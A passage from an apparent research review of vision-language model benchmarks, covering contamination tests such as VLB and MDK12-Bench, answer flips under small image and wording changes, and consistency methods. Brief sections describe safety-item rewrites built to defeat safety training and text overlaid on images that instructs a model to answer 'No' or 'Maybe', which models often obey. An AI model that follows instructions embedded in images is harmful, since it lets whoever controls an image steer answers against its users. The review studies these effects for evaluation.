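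Safety items are open-ended and have no single stored answer, so the changes have to preserve what counts as a safe response. GPT-4o checks that each new item keeps the original meaning, but Wang and colleagues report no human check of its decisions. In one of their examples, a question about which religious group was "most likely responsible for the terrorist attack" becomes one about which faith-based organisation was "likely responsible for the violent incident". The new wording is milder, so a model might reasonably treat it differently. A picture generated from a caption can also lose the detail that made the original request unsafe.

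Wang and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that models may have memorised safe answers and that training data leaked. Their main results can't establish this, because the attack technique is designed to defeat safety training whether or not a model has seen the items. To do so, they would need to apply the same changes to new safety items and find that scores drop less.

### Newer models

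No one seems to have published a full rerun of VLB on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, who applied the changes from their main safety tests to MMBench and MM-Vet. On MMBench, OpenAI's o3 fell from 84.8% to 82.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 86.8% to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90.1% to 87.5%. Across 17 models, the average drop was 2.4 points on MMBench and 3.0 on MM-Vet. GPT-4o lost 1.3 points on MM-Vet, compared with 30 under VLB's hardest pair of changes, so the size of a drop depends heavily on which changes the tester chooses.

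*KBE-DME* (Zhang, Zhang and Wan, 2025) argues that VLB sometimes leaves the core of a question untouched, so it keeps the image and writes a new question that needs an extra fact. For example, "What kind of birds are those?", with the answer "woodpecker", becomes a question about the birds' taxonomic order. On the benchmark OK-VQA, requiring one extra fact lowered GPT-4o's score by 2.7 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 8.4 and that of the small open model LLaVA-OneVision by 16.9. The paper suggests that a large drop at this first step may be a sign of contamination. Missing knowledge could also explain the drop, since a small model may not know, for example, that woodpeckers belong to the order Piciformes.

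*MMBench-Live* directly tests how VLB-style edits affect the confidence, not the accuracy, of a 2025 model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "correct". The model then does the same with a paraphrase of the question. If it has memorised the original wording, it should be more confident on the original than on the paraphrase.

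The average gap rose from 0.012 on the original MMBench to 0.042 after either adding an object or outpainting the image, and to 0.038 after removing an object. If the gap measures memorisation, the edits appeared to increase it, which is the opposite of what VLB is meant to do. More likely, the edits made the model more sensitive to wording for some other reason. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the increase, since removing an object usually makes questions slightly easier.

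The same test found a gap of 0.006 on 5,900 newly written questions about recently uploaded images, few of which the model could have seen. About half of the gap on the original benchmark may therefore not come from leaked items. Six open models ranked in a similar order on the new questions and on the original MMBench, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is only modest evidence because there are so few models, but it agrees with VLB's results on SEEDBench, where altering the items lowered the scores and left the order of the models almost unchanged.

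## Results on school exam questions

School exam questions are at high risk of leaking into training data because anyone, including model developers, can download past papers. Zhou and colleagues collected the questions in MDK12-Bench from open online repositories, altered some of them, and tested six vision-language models on both versions. Five models scored 9 to 17 points lower on the altered questions, a larger drop than most models showed after a single change in VLB, and the sixth scored about one point lower. But one of the alterations changes the type of question, which also changes the chance of guessing the answer, so the drops are a poor measure of memorisation.

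### Scores before and after the changes

MDK12-Bench covers six subjects, including mathematics, chemistry and geography, and labels each question easy, medium or hard. The altered test used 2,637 questions with images (695 easy, 818 medium and 1,124 hard). It applied three text changes (synonyms, paraphrases and format conversion) and three image changes (plain padding, inverted colours with noise, and mild restyling). A GPT-based judge could give partial credit, such as half a mark for filling one of two blanks correctly.

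The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows what share of its margin above chance each model lost. Chance is 25%, because each question has four options.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Share of score lost | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 58.1 | 41.6 | 16.5 | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.4 | 47.0 | 9.4 | 17% | 30% |
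| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 20% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7 | 31.4 | 15.3 | 33% | 71% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 41.7 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 37% | 93% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27.3 | 26.1 | 1.2 | 4% | 52% |

The paper gives the average drop as 13.7 points, but the six drops in the table average 11.4. Leaving out Qwen2-VL-7B raises the average only to 13.4. The team tested more models on the unaltered questions, so the published average may include models missing from the table.

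GPT-4o's overall score also doesn't match its scores by difficulty, which are 54.1% on easy questions, 53.7% on medium and 35.4% on hard. Their average, weighted by the number of questions, is 46.0%, well below the printed 51.2%. The same calculation for the altered questions gives 40.2%, so the drop would be about 6 points instead of 10.3. The hard score may be a misprint. If it were 45.4%, the weighted average would be 51.1%, and the drop on hard questions would be 10.6 points instead of the printed 0.6.

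With 2,637 questions, the standard error of each drop is at most about 1.4 points, even assuming the two tests are unrelated. Five of the drops are therefore much too large to be due to chance, while Qwen2-VL-7B's is indistinguishable from zero.

### Which changes cost the most

Zhou and colleagues tested combinations of changes on InternVL2.5-8B and report that accuracy fell by 12.7 points with all three image changes and by 18.6 points with all three text changes. Single text changes also lowered accuracy more than single image changes did. The team concludes that models rely mainly on the text and use the picture as a supplement. But the comparison is uneven, because converting a question to another format can alter the task much more than adding a border to a picture.

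A labelling error makes the results harder to interpret. The team defines T2 as paraphrasing and T3 as format conversion, but then names "sentence paraphrasing (T3)" as one of the most harmful changes and concludes that models are vulnerable to rewording. The printed paraphrasing instructions are also labelled T2, so T3 is probably format conversion and the mistake is in the discussion. If so, the result is evidence about answer formats, and little evidence about whether models can cope with a reworded question.

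Oddly, InternVL2.5-8B also lost 18.6 points from the text changes alone, but only 15.6 in the main test, which included image changes as well. The main test may have used milder combinations. The team's published algorithm pairs every accepted version of the question with every accepted version of the image, including the originals. If the judge accepts everything, an item has 4 × 4 = 16 versions. Nine of these change both the question and the image, six change only one, and one is the unaltered item. Only a quarter of the 16 have a converted format.

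The figures for the combinations may instead be relative drops. For a model that starts at 41.7%, they would then be 7.8 points for the text changes and 5.3 for the image changes, which add up to slightly less than 15.6. This would fit the team's statement that combining text and image changes lowers the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### Whether stronger models are more sensitive

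Zhou and colleagues conclude that the leading models are more sensitive to the changes, especially models trained to reason at length before answering. Across the six models, the correlation between a model's original score and its drop is 0.64. But the positive correlation depends entirely on Qwen2-VL-7B, which had the lowest original score and hardly any drop. Without it, the correlation is −0.32, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

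Qwen2-VL-7B's score may have dropped so little because the model was already close to guessing. On easy questions, its score rose by 2.8 points after the changes, a difference that could be due to chance. Its small drop is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and InternVL2.5-8B lost almost the same number of points, although the Gemini model's margin above the 25% expected from guessing was twice as large. If the two models were equally unstable, the Gemini model should have lost more points. InternVL2.5-8B therefore lost a much larger share of its accuracy above the guessing rate.

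The correction for guessing is rough because the exams also include fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, where guessing seldom works. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 20.5% on the altered hard questions, so the true score from guessing must be lower than 25%. If it is 12.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 21% of its margin above that score and InternVL2.5-8B lost 53%. The five stronger models keep the same order, but the share lost by Qwen2-VL-7B falls from 52% to 8%.

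The evidence about reasoning models comes from one pair of models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 7.1 points more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a difference too large to be chance. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation if the two models had similar training data. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning model reached the limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before finishing its answers. In a sample of errors, the team found more incomplete answers from the reasoning models than from their ordinary counterparts. Turning a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one requires a longer answer, which would make a cut-off more likely.

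### Easy questions that became harder than medium ones

GPT-4o scored about the same on the original easy and medium questions (54.1% and 53.7%). After the changes, it scored 35.7% on the easy questions and 51.3% on the medium ones. This gap of nearly 16 points is about six times its standard error. InternVL2.5-8B scored 23.5% on the altered easy questions, 27.5% on medium and 30.8% on hard, the reverse of its original order. Averaged over all six models, scores fell by 16 points on easy questions, 9 on medium and 8 on hard.

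Zhou and colleagues suggest that hard questions are more resistant because they require deeper reasoning and depend less on superficial cues. That could explain a smaller drop on hard questions, but not why models ended up scoring lower on easy questions than on the others. A floor effect can't explain this either, since it would bring the scores closer together without reversing their order.

Memorisation has the same difficulty as an explanation. Even if models had memorised more of the easy questions, perhaps because more copies of them are online, and the changes made those memories useless, the models should still find it easier to work out the answers to easy questions than to hard ones. The reversal suggests that the changes made the easy questions harder, or spoiled more of their memorised answers.

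Format conversion could have this effect if the levels contain different types of question. The table shows the scores of a model that, in every row, knows 40% of the answers, guesses blindly on the rest, and can't guess correctly on open-ended or fill-in-the-blank questions.

| Conversion | Score before | Score after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options to open-ended | 55% | 40% | −15 |
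| True/false to fill-in-the-blank | 70% | 40% | −30 |
| Fill-in-the-blank to four options | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Open-ended to true/false | 40% | 70% | +30 |

If the easy exams have more multiple-choice questions and the hard exams have more open-ended ones, converting the questions would lower scores on the easy exams and raise them on the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues don't break down results on the altered questions by question type, so this explanation is untested.

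### How much the format can matter

Studies of other benchmarks suggest that answer format can have a large effect. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) asked models to put a character's outfits in order, first with answer options and then without, using the same videos. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score fell from 23.3% to 2.9%, InternVL2's from 38.0% to 13.0% and a Qwen model's from 37.2% to 19.2%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only about 50 questions and open-ended answers could earn half marks. Still, the drops of 18 to 25 points exceed any overall drop in MDK12-Bench.

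*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* also found higher scores with answer options than without them, for every method and video dataset it tested. In *VLRS-Bench* (2026), which asks about satellite and aerial images, models averaged 52.6% on single-choice questions and 9.0% on fill-in-the-blank questions. The two formats used different questions, so some of that gap may come from their content.

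*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) changed only the labels and punctuation around answer options and found large shifts in accuracy and frequent changes in model rankings. It traced part of the problem to how models split text into tokens, which is unrelated to whether they had seen the questions before.

Converting questions to an open-ended format probably explains only part of the score drops in MDK12-Bench. If all the original questions had four options, InternVL2.5-8B's score of 41.7% would mean that it could answer about 22% of them without guessing. Removing the options would then lower its score by 19 points, more than the 15.6 it lost, so conversion could in principle explain that whole drop. But the same calculation predicts that Qwen2-VL-7B would fall to about 3%, and it stayed at 26.1%. The altered set must still have had many questions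 on which a weak model could guess correctly or earn partial credit.

Wrong stored answers could explain another part of the drop. The judge's printed prompt checks only text, and the paper gives no human estimate of how many altered items have a wrong stored answer. If a quarter of the stored answers were wrong and models never matched them by chance, a model starting at 47% would lose about 12 points, roughly the average drop. But wrong stored answers alone wouldn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash lost so much less than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on the same questions.

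### Two readings of the same drops

The team has interpreted these drops in different ways. In their first preprint, from April 2025, they took the drops as a sign that models rely on a question's context and not on memory. In the August 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues listed three possible causes of the leading models' sensitivity: greater awareness of context, longer chains of reasoning, and overfitting to training data. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 repeats this list in its results section, but its introduction says only that the average drop "may stem from overfitting to static pretraining data".

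The two readings make opposite assumptions about whether a model still recognises an altered question. A drop suggests the model was working from the context if it still recognises the question, but may mean it had depended on memory if it doesn't. The test measures only the drop, so it can't show which assumption is right.

Like VLB, MDK12-Bench lacks a comparison with questions the models can't have seen. It already labels each question with its exam year, so it could have compared the drop on old exams with the drop on exams published after the models were trained.

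Suppose a model can work out 60% of the answers on both the old and the new exams, and has also memorised a third of the old questions. It scores 73% on the old exams and 60% on the new ones. If the changes make its memory useless and the questions harder, its score might fall to 50% on both. The drop would be 23 points on the old exams and 10 on the new ones, and the 13-point difference would be due to memorisation. Both sets would need the same mix of question types, or format conversion could produce a difference by itself.

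A small translation experiment gives weak, indirect evidence against memorisation. Zhou and colleagues translated the English benchmark into Chinese, the original language of many of the questions. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had memorised the Chinese exam pages, it might have done better in Chinese. It scored about the same on easy and medium questions and clearly lower on hard ones. The evidence is weak because translating the questions back into Chinese would rarely restore their original wording, and the team suspects that translation garbled some of the formulas and technical terms.

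### Older and newer exams

Comparing results across exam years provides separate evidence, based on unaltered questions. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy was lower on the newest exams than on the oldest, by 12.3 points for easy questions, 13.4 for medium and 11.6 for hard. They suggest that newer exams contain new concepts and wording that appeared less often in the models' training data. Leaked answers would also produce this pattern, since older exams have had more time to spread online.

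The supplement to the August preprint lists scores for each year from 2016 to 2025. The table gives averages for its five models: QVQ-72B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-4o and the two Gemini models.

| Level | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Drop from 2016 to 2025, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63.3% | 71.1% | 60.9% | 51.1% | 12.2 |
| Medium | 67.0% | 58.6% | 54.4% | 53.0% | 14.0 |
| Hard | 54.9% | 46.9% | 41.8% | 52.4% | 2.5 |

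The drop for hard questions is 2.5 points, much smaller than the 11.6 points given in the text. Comparing the first three years with the last three, which is less sensitive to an unusual year, gives drops of about 8, 12 and 12 points. Models do seem to have scored lower on recent exams at all three difficulty levels.

Scores by exam year don't fit a simple explanation based on leaked answers. GPT-4o and QVQ-72B date from 2024, so few 2025 exams should have been in their training data. If leaks were the main reason for high scores, scores should be particularly low on those exams. From 2024 to 2025, the average did fall by 10 points on easy questions, but it rose by 11 on hard questions, and all five models improved on these. On medium questions, most of the decline had happened by 2021, and exams from that year are old enough for all five models to have trained on them.

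The results for individual models are also erratic. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 48.4% on easy questions from 2016 and 78.4% on those from 2017. GPT-4o scored 70.4% on hard questions from 2017 and 33.1% on those from 2021. Swings this large suggest that some years have few questions, or a different mix of subjects and formats. Either would make a comparison between the first and last year unreliable.

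The exams may also have become harder. A "medium" question from 2025 isn't necessarily as difficult as a "medium" question from 2016, and MDK12-Bench has no student scores to check this. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) includes statistics on how students answered each item in Japan's national school assessment. If students also did worse on newer questions, greater difficulty would be a more likely explanation than leaked answers.

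### Newly published exams

Using new exam papers avoids both leaked answers and errors introduced by rewriting. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,114 mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology questions from 200 Chinese high school papers published in 2026. On the first batch, Gemini 3 Pro scored between 79% and 91% depending on the subject. It is very unlikely to have memorised the answers, because it was released in November 2025, before the papers were published. GPT-4o scored only 29% to 44%, so the models tested in MDK12-Bench are now a poor guide to what the best models can do on school exams.

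LiveK12Bench also shows how much presentation can matter when leaks are unlikely. For questions with complex layouts, it compared the usual input, in which text and pictures are already separated, with an image of the whole exam page. Eleven models scored 26 to 38 points lower with the whole page. This is a harder task and not just a change of appearance, because the model must also find the right question among the others. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the scores listed for the usual input are identical to the models' mathematics scores on the first batch and may come from different questions.

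Researchers still use MDK12-Bench, which has been online since 2025. In *OmniEdu*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) included it in their tests of models trained for teaching, after removing any training example that overlapped with the test questions. This protects against test questions leaking through the training data they added, but not through the data developers had already used to train the underlying models.

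## How often harmless changes flip an answer

Shifting a photograph by a few pixels doesn't make a question harder, unlike many of the changes in VLB and MDK12-Bench. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that image changes of this kind flip 4% to 9% of an open model's answers on average. For most of the models, the answer flips at least once on about a third of images.

The researchers used four benchmarks. NaturalBench has 7,600 items and pairs each question with two photographs for which the correct answers differ, so a model can't do well without using the images. SEEDBench has about 14,000 items on topics such as counting and spatial relations. TextVQA and DocVQA, with 5,000 items each, test whether a model can read text in photographs and documents.

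### Small changes to the image

The table gives results for five open models on NaturalBench across all 27 image changes. The last column shows how many images would have their answer flip at least once if flips were independent and equally likely for every image.

| Model | Altered images that flip the answer | Images with at least one flip | Expected if flips were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
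| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% | 67% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% | 92% |

In every model, the answer flips on far fewer images than it would if flips were independent, so the instability is concentrated in certain images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answer never flips on 64% of the images. On each of the other 36%, it flips for about 19% of the changes, or roughly five out of 27.

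The flip rates on the other three benchmarks were similar. At least one image change flipped Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 34% of the images in SEEDBench, 37% in DocVQA and 38% in TextVQA. Rotation flipped the answer for about a quarter of the images in DocVQA and TextVQA, but only 14% in SEEDBench. DocVQA and TextVQA test reading, and tilted text is harder to read, so a 30-degree rotation isn't entirely harmless in those two benchmarks.

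Counting questions were also unstable. On SEEDBench, small shifts flipped the answer at least once for 31% of the images in counting questions, compared with 14% for questions about the overall scene. Part of this may be because the shift wraps pixels around to the opposite edge of the image, which can split a person at the edge into two half-figures and could change the count.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* used nearly the same image changes on about 14,000 SEEDBench samples with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. At least one change flipped the answer for 37.6% of the images. The study compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options instead of having it write an answer, so randomness in text generation can't explain the flips.

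In the same study, shifting the picture turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. If the shifts had mainly stopped the model from recalling memorised answers, the losses should have far outnumbered the gains. The near balance suggests that the model was unsure of these items and that a small change could change its answer in either direction. Rotation was less balanced, with 390 losses and 262 gains.

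### GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested two commercial models on 560 NaturalBench images. Each cell shows the share of altered images that flipped the answer, then the share of original images with at least one flip.

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 8%, 19% | 7%, 17% |
| Border or crop | 8%, 18% | 7%, 17% |
| Rotation | 8%, 15% | 8%, 16% |
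| Shrinking | 8%, 8% | 6%, 6% |
| Shrinking with a border | 8%, 11% | 8%, 10% |
| Overlaid text | 34%, 92% | 12%, 41% |

Except when text was overlaid on the image, these models were about as unstable as the much smaller open ones. But GPT-4o's flip rate was 8% for every other type of change, which could be a sign of random variation between runs. Gemini Pro 1.5 changed about as many answers when Zou and colleagues repeated their questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues give no flip rate for repeated runs on unaltered images, so the image changes may have caused only some of these flips.

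Over all 27 changes, GPT-4o's answer flipped at least once for 93% of the images, and Gemini's for 49%. These totals are misleading as measures of visual stability because they include the overlaid text, which adds an instruction. Two of the six overlaid texts are instructions to answer "Maybe" or "I don't know", neither of which is ever the right answer on NaturalBench. A model that followed only those two would change its answer on a third of the overlaid images and at least once for every original image, and GPT-4o's figures are close to that.

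The effect of overlaid text depends on its wording. When the right answer was yes, adding "Answer 'No'" to the image lowered accuracy from 73% to 52%, and adding "Answer 'Yes'" raised it to 81%. On questions with lettered options, where yes and no aren't possible answers, the same texts changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tested how much of the effect comes from covering part of the image. An overlaid instruction flipped 19.2% of answers, while a random string in the same place flipped 6.4% and an empty box 4.3%. The large flip rates for overlaid text are therefore mainly evidence that models follow instructions in images, which is a security problem.

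### Rewording and translation

On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to all 10 paraphrases for 67% of the items, and to all 11 translations for 61%. Its answer stayed the same under every image change for 71% of the items, and under all the changes to image, wording and language for 43%. The first table implies 64% for image changes rather than 71%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

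Faulty paraphrases may account for many of the flips after rewording. If 3% of Rosenfeld and colleagues' paraphrases were faulty, about 26% of the items would have at least one faulty paraphrase. For comparison, a paraphrase flipped the answer on 33% of the items. But a model won't always change its answer when a paraphrase is faulty.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, using pictures of familiar objects with an unexpected property, such as a blue banana. They tested three models on 100 items each, wording the question in eight ways, and compared how strongly each model favoured the answer in the picture (blue) over the usual one (yellow). The preferred answer stayed the same across all eight wordings for 81.7% of the items. This is higher than Rosenfeld and colleagues' 67%, but the test used fewer wordings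 and compared only two answers.

### Stable answers are more often right

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy on NaturalBench was 78.7%. On the 43% of items where its answer never changed, it was 91%. The accuracy on the remaining items must then have been about 69%:

(78.7 − 0.43 × 91) / 0.57 ≈ 69

The gap is wider for image changes alone. The model's original answer was correct on 88% of the items that were stable under every image change, which implies about 56% on items where at least one change flipped the answer. That is only slightly better than guessing, which would get 50% because NaturalBench questions have two possible answers.

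The model gave the same wrong answer to every version of 9% of the most stable items, or about 4% of the benchmark. The stored answer may be wrong for some of these items.

Models tend to be unstable on some of the same items, though the link is weak. Correlations in stability between pairs of models ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, with the highest between the two Qwen models. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this overlap to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. They recorded which types of change flipped the small open models' answers to each item, trained a simple classifier on three-quarters of the items, and tested it on the rest.

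At one setting, the classifier marked about 36% of Gemini's answers as reliable, and 92% of those were correct. They included 40% of all Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% when answers were selected by Gemini's own confidence at the same precision. The method could be useful when a commercial model's confidence isn't available, but the gain is modest because 82% of all Gemini's answers were correct. About 77% of the answers that the classifier didn't mark as reliable were also correct, so it is much better at identifying correct answers than at finding errors.

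### Rewording compared with changes of meaning

Chou and colleagues report MM-R3 results for three open models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. The share of consistent answers ranged from 49% to 66% after rephrasing, 19% to 62% after restyling and 32% to 66% after masking.

These figures are much lower than those for small image changes, but they measure something different. The answers are open-ended, and two answers count as consistent only if their similarity score is above 0.7, so answers that mean the same thing can be scored as inconsistent because they are worded differently. Masking also hides the object that the model needs to identify, so the model may have to guess, and a change in its guess doesn't show much fragility.

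In PARC, Schmalfuss and colleagues tested 22 models on both harmless changes and changes that alter the right answer. Most of the questions ask which of two pictures fits a description, such as the animal with longer fur. The table gives average consistency, scaled so that 1 means the model always kept or changed its answer as it should and 0 is the score expected from random guessing.

| Change | Answer should | Consistency |
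|---|---|---|
| Blur the image | Stay the same | 0.79 |
| Turn the question into an instruction | Stay the same | 0.78 |
| Shorten the question | Stay the same | 0.73 |
| Rotate the image by 90 degrees | Stay the same | 0.67 |
| Lengthen the question | Stay the same | 0.63 |
| Brighten the image | Stay the same | 0.63 |
| Swap the two pictures | Change | 0.46 |
| Add "not" to the question | Change | 0.35 |
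| Replace "more" with "less" | Change | 0.24 |
| Use the opposite term, such as "shorter" | Change | 0.09 |
| Replace the correct picture with one that isn't correct | Change | 0.00 |

On a question with two options, a consistency of 0.78 means 11% of the answers flipped, and 0.63 means about 19% did. The models did far worse when the answer should have changed. A low flip rate can be misleading, because a model whose answers depend little on the wording or the picture will also give stable answers.

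### Distorted images

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models on samples of MMBench (869 items) and MMMU-Pro (532 items), a harder version of MMMU with ten answer options. Most of their 49 image changes come in mild, medium and strong versions. Many of the changes are distortions a person would notice at once, so they test robustness to poor images more than stability under harmless changes.

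Changes to the image's geometry lowered accuracy the most. On MMBench, the strongest setting for enlarging the image lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model, and strong uneven stretching lowered it by 23 to 29. Darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average. A mild "glass blur", which looks like frosted glass, reduced it by 8.1 points.

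The result for enlargement is puzzling, because an image enlarged six times still contains everything in the original, and a model that shrinks large images should recover nearly the same picture. The printed settings list only the enlargement factor. If the program also crops the enlarged image to its original size, most of the scene would be missing and a drop of 30 points would be unsurprising. Glass blur is also odd, because the strong version did less harm than the mild one. For the Qwen3-VL models, the drop shrank from 7.0 to 4.1 points as the blur increased.

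Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues call the first two failures catastrophic, but they did not update the stored answers, even for questions about colours or about left and right. Scores fell most on questions about image style, by 5.3 points on average, and some of the changes alter the style itself. Part of the drop therefore comes from stored answers that are no longer correct for the changed image.

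Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of mild distortions lowered MMBench scores by no more than a point. Drops were smaller still on MMMU-Pro, but the models relied less on the images there. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 12 points on MMMU-Pro and 47 on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B even scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with distorted images than with clear ones, which suggests it hardly used them.

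### Resolution

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,200 items at 12 image sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer edge. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.3% at the smallest size to 56.7% at the largest, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 36.2% to 59.9%. Most of the improvement came below about 560 pixels.

Res-Bench concludes that models lack robustness to resolution, based partly on the total of all rises and falls in accuracy from one image size to the next. For GPT-4o, this total is 15.7 points, but accuracy rose by 14.4 points overall, so nearly all of the total is the ordinary benefit of a clearer picture. For Qwen2.5-VL, the total is 29.9 points, of which 23.7 are the overall rise. The rest comes from two small dips, which could be due to chance in a test of 1,200 items. Res-Bench is better evidence that small pictures are hard to read than that models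 are unstable.

Each extra 100 pixels of resolution raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points on questions about reading text, but by only 0.2 points on questions about the general content of a scene.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues added plain borders that made 224-pixel images up to six times as wide, without shrinking the original picture. Accuracy changed by about a point at most. An empty border may therefore do little harm unless the model shrinks the whole image to fit a fixed size. Some answers may still have flipped, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the accuracy score.

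### Why answers flip

Part of the instability seems to come from how a model resizes an image and divides it into patches. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, shrinking the image to 90% of its size flipped 8% to 9% of the Qwen models' answers but only 2% of the other open models'. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same small square, so it gets almost the same input either way. Qwen2.5-VL processes images at their own size, so shrinking an image changes how the model divides it into patches.

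Li and colleagues also found that accuracy varied more with image size in models like Qwen2.5-VL than in most models that cut large images into tiles. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that geometric distortions do so much damage because they disturb the contents of the patches, but they don't test this.

Image processing can't explain why rewording a question also flips answers. Schmalfuss and colleagues checked whether some model families in PARC were steadier only because they accepted larger images. The differences between families didn't shrink when only the text changed, though they should have if image size were the cause.

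A more general cause is uncertainty. When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a slight change to the image or the text can flip its answer. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, stability under image changes had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's confidence. Items that were unstable under image changes also tended to be unstable under text changes, and confidence accounted for about three-quarters of that statistical link.

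Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, found something similar inside longer answers. They compared the text a model wrote about an original image with the text it wrote about a slightly altered one, to find where the next word changed. At 93% of these points, the model's two most likely next words differed in probability by less than 30 percentage points, compared with 12% of the other points. In one example, two nearly identical explanations first differed when the model wrote "another task" instead of "a new task", and they ended with different answers.

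Based on the numbers of points that Jung and colleagues analysed, the next word stayed the same in about four-fifths of near-ties. Near-ties also can't explain every flip. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' question about monarch butterflies, the probability of "yes" swung widely as the picture moved by a few pixels, rather than staying near 50%. The model answered in a single word, so a small difference couldn't have grown over the course of a long explanation.

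The evidence on whether larger models are more stable is mixed. In PARC, larger models were usually more stable than smaller ones from the same family, but the family mattered more than size. InternVL2-2B was about as reliable as LLaVA-1.5-13B, which is more than six times its size. Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that carefully selected training data explains the differences between families, although they compared only a few. *Same Answer, Different Representations* found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

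### Making answers more consistent

Chou and colleagues propose adjusting a model while it is answering a question, a method they call test-time consistency. It doesn't use the stored answer, and works as follows:

1. The model answers several variants of the same item, such as paraphrases of the question.
2. The system groups similar answers together and takes the most common answer in the largest group as the consensus.
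3. It adjusts the model's weights so that the variants produce more similar word probabilities and the consensus answer becomes more likely.
4. It repeats the adjustment up to four times and keeps the version of the model whose answers agree most.

The table shows the effect on Qwen2-VL in the three MM-R3 tests.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
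|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 66.7% | 72.1% | 65.8% | 93.6% |
| Restyling | 21.1% | 22.6% | 61.7% | 99.1% |
| Masking | 29.1% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 99.5% |

Consistency rose far more than accuracy. After the adjustment, the model gave nearly identical answers to almost all the restyled images, and most of those answers were wrong. Part of the gain in consistency is expected, because the method trains the model to agree on the same variants that the test compares. The rise in accuracy after rephrasing is more encouraging. On the original questions of OK-VQA, a separate benchmark, Qwen2-VL improved from 54.1% to 58.6%, while LLaVA-1.5 got slightly worse.

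The method needs access to the model's weights, so users can't apply it to a closed commercial model, and the extra training steps slow down every answer. A majority vote over the variants would also produce a single answer, without changing the model.

FlipDir, a method from Jung and colleagues, requires no retraining. It finds patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany flips and dampens them whenever the next word is uncertain. On physics questions whose images had slightly altered exposure, it restored 64.5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers. But it also changed about 13% of the model's answers to the original images.

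Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on images of many sizes, but this had little effect on its stability. Its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, while the sum of the changes in accuracy between sizes fell only from 22.4 to 22.0 points.

### Models released in 2026

Few studies have measured the stability of models released in 2026. The most recent figures come from Jung and colleagues, who slightly changed the exposure of images in M3CoT, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

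| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The more accurate models were more stable, but even GPT-5.5 changed nearly a tenth of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answers more than twice as often, although its accuracy was almost the same.

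The flip rates are probably shares of images that flipped at least once over several exposure settings. To build their benchmark, Jung and colleagues searched for a change that would flip each answer, which took an average of about 13 model calls per image. Only 8.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's original answers were wrong, so if the figures came from one change per image, at least 13.5% of the items would have gone from right to wrong. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a barely visible change. The flip rates are therefore not comparable with the 8% for single changes to GPT-4o's images.

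Random variation could also explain some of the flips. These models write long explanations before answering, and each repeated attempt at the same item is another chance to reach a different answer. Jung and colleagues' main results don't include a flip rate for repeated runs on the original images. That rate would show how much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 comes from the exposure changes.

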